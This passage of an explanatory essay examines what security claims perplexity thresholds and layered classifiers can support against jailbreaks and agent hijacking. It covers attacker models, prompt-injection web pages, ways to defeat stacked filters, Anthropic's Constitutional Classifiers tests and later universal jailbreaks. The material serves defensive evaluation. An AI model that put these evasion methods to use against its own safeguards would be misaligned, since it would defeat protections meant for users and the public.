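Jain and colleagues' assumptions fit a public chat service quite well if the attacker has to search by sending it prompts. GCG's usual 256,000 queries would take three days at one per second, and more than eight months on an account that allows 1,000 prompts a day. But an attacker can also run the search on an open model and send only the result, and skilled people need far fewer attempts than GCG. A limit on computation is therefore a weak basis for a security claim about a chat service, and a limit on the number of prompts is a better one as long as accounts are hard to open.

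The right assumption also depends on the harm the filter is meant to prevent. If it exists to stop rude jokes, most users will give up after a few refusals, and an expert who gets through does little damage. If a single success could help someone build a weapon, the operator has to plan for the best attacker, as Nasr and colleagues do.

An agent that reads web pages is harder to protect. The attacker writes a page and waits for somebody's agent to read it, so the operator has no account to suspend. The attacker usually can't see what a stranger's agent did, but can subscribe to the same product and test the page on their own agent first. The attack also doesn't have to be reliable. If 10,000 agents read a page that hijacks 1 percent of them, the attacker controls 100 agents.

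CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped analyze a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 leading models in the contest. Nasr and colleagues' assumptions are clearly the safer choice for agents.

A perplexity limit also flags harmless web pages more often than harmless short prompts. Suppose a filter flags 0.1 percent of eight-token windows in natural text. If the windows were independent, a page with 250 separate windows would have a 22 percent chance of at least one flag. To flag only 0.1 percent of 250-window pages, the filter could flag only about four windows in a million, which requires a higher limit and so lets the attacker use text with higher perplexity. In practice the windows aren't independent, so ordinary articles would be flagged less often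 than these figures suggest and pages of code much more often.

### What a threshold can claim against each attacker

The table lists six kinds of attacker, the assumptions an operator can still rely on against each, and the strongest security claim a fixed threshold can then support.

| Attacker | Assumptions that remain | What the threshold may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental misuse, by someone who isn't trying to evade the filter | All four, if tests confirm separation and stability | True-positive and false-positive rates on similar traffic |
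| Copied attacks, which someone pastes unchanged from a public source | Binding, and separation for the attacks on the list | The share of a named and dated list that it blocks |
| Informed attacker with one try | Isolation | The share of attacks written for this filter that it blocks on the first attempt |
| Informed attacker with feedback | Binding, but only as far as a search of the same length has tested it | Attack success after a stated number of attempts |
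| Attacker with the scoring model | Isolation in name only, since the attacker tries many wordings in private and sends one | The extra computation and the loss of attack success that it causes |
| Attacker with many accounts | None, if the harm can lie in several requests | How it treats single requests, with no claim about the total harm |

A fixed threshold may support only a small security claim against an attacker who has the scoring model. Boreiko and colleagues' pair-counting filter raised the computation per attack only about one and a half times.

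In every row, the operator can still make a claim about the false-positive rate, as long as honest users' prompts continue to resemble the calibration set.

Once an expert publishes a working prompt, anyone can copy it, so a filter that did well against copied attacks last month may fail against them today. A claim about copied attacks therefore holds only until someone publishes a new attack that gets past the filter.

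### A model claim and an overclaim

Suppose the bookseller whose chatbot must not reveal the murderer in a detective novel wants to tell publishers how good its filter is. With invented results, a claim that includes the necessary conditions might read:

> In November 2026, ten testers tried to make the chatbot name the murderer in 40 detective novels. They knew how the filter works, had its scoring model and threshold, and saw every reply. Each tester used one account and could send up to 500 prompts per novel. Their strongest attack, a program that reworded the question and checked each version against the filter, got the right name for 6 of the 40 novels. The bookseller chose the threshold using 20,000 English customer prompts from October 2026. The filter blocked 0.8 percent of 5,000 later customer prompts. Nobody tested attackers who use several accounts.

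An overclaim about the same filter might be "Our filter stops 99 percent of attempts to reveal an ending." The figure could be accurate for 1,000 jailbreaks that the bookseller had copied from the web. The table shows what a publisher couldn't learn from it.

| Condition | Model claim | What might be true under the overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Getting the murderer's name | An attempt counts as stopped even if the reply gives strong hints |
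| Knowledge | Design, scoring model and threshold | The testers had never heard of the filter |
| Feedback | Every reply | The testers never saw the results |
| Budget | 500 prompts per tester and novel | Each attack had one try |
| Account linkage | One account per tester, several accounts untested | A new account gets around every limit |
| Calibration traffic | Customers' English prompts from October 2026 | The threshold suits prompts that no customer would write |
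| False-positive rate | 0.8 percent | The filter blocks half of all honest questions |
| Test date | November 2026 | The test is older than the current chatbot |
| Strongest attack | Automated rewording, 6 of 40 novels | The 99 percent is an average over weak attacks |

The model claim is still uncertain. If the 40 novels are a random sample of the shop's stock, the same attack would probably work on between 7 and 29 percent of all its detective novels. That range accounts for chance in the choice of novels, but not for a better attack. Nasr and colleagues argue that no experiment can prove a defense robust, and that testers can at most try hard to break it and fail. The value of a claim therefore depends on how hard the testers tried, and it declines as attacks improve.

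### Official guidance on testing safeguards

Government testers have reached similar conclusions. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, recommends using attacks made for the system under test. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacked an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated office. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for their strongest new attack on tasks they had set aside for the test. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings. The model is long out of date, but the gap illustrates how much a test with old attacks can miss.

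CAISI also advises testers to repeat attacks and to report results for each task. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57 percent with one attempt to 80 percent with 25. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed, and the second figure would be close to 100 percent. The attack must therefore have rarely or never worked on some tasks, however often the testers repeated it. The tasks also differed greatly in harm, from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom, so the average could be low even if the attack often succeeded on the task that matters most.

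UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan, and comes with a template of questions for developers. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* covers how to use the results and gives an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The bookseller's claim would need something similar before anyone could act on it. Getting 6 of 40 names may be acceptable for detective novels, but that rate would be far too high for instructions to make a weapon. An operator should decide which rate would be unacceptable before the test, because it is tempting to accept any result afterwards.

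Outside testers can also find weaknesses that a company's own staff miss. Anthropic reports that government testers built automated tools that gradually improve an attack, one of which turned a fairly weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. The testers also advised the company on what evidence it needed and how to monitor a system after release.

### Three filters that each miss 10 percent

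Companies often use several filters together so that one can catch what another misses. If three filters each miss 10 percent of attacks and their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. Writing $M_i$ for a miss by filter *i*, the general rule is

$$P(\text{all miss}) = P(M_1)\,P(M_2\mid M_1)\,P(M_3\mid M_1, M_2)$$

The second and third factors are 10 percent only if an attack that gets past one filter is no more likely than any other to get past the next. This is doubtful for filters that were trained on similar examples. Suppose 90 percent of attacks are easy to spot and each filter misses 2 percent of them, while the other 10 percent are well disguised and each filter misses 82 percent of those. Each filter still misses 10 percent overall, but all three miss about 5.5 percent of the attacks, which is 55 times the 0.1 percent expected if their misses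 were independent. An attacker who sends only well-disguised attacks gets past all three filters 55 percent of the time.

An attacker who targets all three filters can do even better by searching for text that lowers every score. If the search works, the second and third factors approach 1, and the extra filters only make the search take more effort. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters this way.

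Revealing which filter blocked a prompt can weaken layered defenses further. Suppose there are three filters, and one wording in ten passes each independently. An attacker who learns only whether a prompt passed all three needs about 1,000 attempts on average. If the system reveals which filter blocked the prompt, and the attacker can defeat the filters one at a time, about 30 attempts are enough. An operator can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever filter fired. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, noted that leading AI companies were relying on such layers against catastrophic misuse even though it was unclear how secure the layers were.

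Filters that work in different ways make less similar mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared a probe that reads the chatbot's hidden states with two classifiers that read the text. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests, the probe's scores correlated less with the small text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the small text classifier's let through far fewer attacks than using either alone. But those attacks were fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how well the pair would stop an attacker trying to lower both scores.

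Independence is more plausible when a layer doesn't judge text. Wording that fools a classifier doesn't help an attacker pass an identity check, or get an agent to send money if the software requires the user to confirm every payment.

### Using a cheap threshold to decide what to check

An operator can use a threshold to choose which prompts get a slower and more accurate check, rather than which to refuse. Jain and colleagues suggested this for perplexity, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggested it for CPD Online. A false alarm then uses some extra computation, but the user still gets an answer, so the operator can set the threshold much lower.

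If the cheap check costs $c_1$ per prompt, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and the threshold sends on a share *e* of the traffic, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

If every prompt gets a check that takes 1 unit of compute and 5 percent also get one that takes 100, the average is 6 units per prompt, compared with 100 if every prompt went straight to the larger check.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a system of this kind that protects Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5 percent of them to a text classifier, and the system refuses 0.05 percent of all exchanges. If it refused every exchange the probe flagged, it would refuse about 110 times as many.

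The threshold on the low-compute first check still limits how many attacks the system can catch. If it sends 98 percent of attacks to the second check, which catches 95 percent of those, the system catches 93 percent of all attacks. If an attacker learns to keep the first score below the threshold half the time, the system catches less than half of the attacks, however good the second check is. An operator can look for this by also running the second check on a small random sample of the prompts that scored below the threshold. Such a threshold can support the modest claim that it saves a stated amount of computation and loses few of the attacks the second check would have caught, as measured on a particular set of attacks.

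### Anthropic's claims for its classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed claims about filters it uses in its products. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Language models write training examples for the classifiers using a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed and forbidden. One classifier checks the prompt, and another scores the answer after every token and stops it if the score crosses a threshold.

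Sharma and colleagues aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks, which reliably get detailed forbidden information on the vast majority of questions in a subject. They reason that a non-expert would need correct help with many steps to make a weapon, so an occasional leaked answer matters much less. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to make a prototype answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody got more than six answers with detail similar to an unprotected model's.

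This is a carefully limited claim, and the researchers acknowledge that some harmful information got out. The prototype refused many more harmless requests than later versions did. The better-known figures, 0.38 percentage points more refusals and 23.7 percent more computation, belong to a later system that Sharma and colleagues tested only with automated evaluations. That system refused more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent without the classifiers. The 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points therefore come from tests of different systems.

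One apparent universal jailbreak of the prototype was actually a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A security claim about a threshold therefore has to cover the software that enforces it as well as the classifier's score.

Further testing exposed weaknesses in the first design. Some attacks scattered a forbidden request through a long text, and others had the model disguise its answer. These attacks also made the model less accurate. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74 percent to 32 percent under one attack and to 49 percent under another. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that judges the answer together with the prompt, then reduced the computation it needs. The table compares four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got useful answers to more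 than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | User requests refused (%) | Computation (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Answer judged with prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036 | 28 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

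Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last version, and none of them found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. The saving in computation is large and easy to measure, but the gain in security is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the last version had been no better than the first, the expected number of high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts would have been 3.7, and testers would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The paper compares its 0.05 percent refusal rate with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but its own measurement for the first design was 0.073 percent.

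Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the version with two text classifiers, with substantial effort and automated tools. The number of hours one group spends testing may therefore not show what another group would find.

### What later attacks changed

A month after the January 2026 paper, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, which presents an automated attack whose only feedback is whether the filter flagged each attempt. The attack produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and also got past GPT-5's prompt filter. UK AISI, where several of the researchers work, says that defenses that check one interaction at a time can't easily stop it, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across traffic, as Brown and colleagues' monitor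 does.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured how much ability models lose when they are jailbroken. On three Claude models, the attack got between 92 and 100 percent of 25 harmful biology prompts past the latest deployed classifier, and the models lost less than 5 percent of their ability. Earlier attacks had left the attacker with a much weaker model. The binding assumption had failed for a score that Anthropic had spent years improving. The January claim still accurately describes what human testers achieved in 1,736 hours, but by February it was no longer accurate to shorten it to "the system resists universal jailbreaks".

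When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". In cybersecurity and biology, blocked requests went to an older model, so users usually still got an answer. SecurityWeek reported that at least 95 percent of sessions involved no switch to the older model, and that testers working for rewards had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours.

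Within days, Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. The US government restricted foreign access to the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone until July 1. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the method unlocked only routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this method in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99 percent figure applies to one known attack, so it belongs in the row for copied attacks.

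The parties disagreed partly because they had no common definition of a serious jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours, according to Anthropic's own documentation. Yet Anthropic wrote at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if UK AISI's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of task to count as universal.

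Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that considers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can obtain it. In one example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. This jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

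In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it. The company's announcement, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), reports that the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent in testing. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but the announcement gives no attack success rate.
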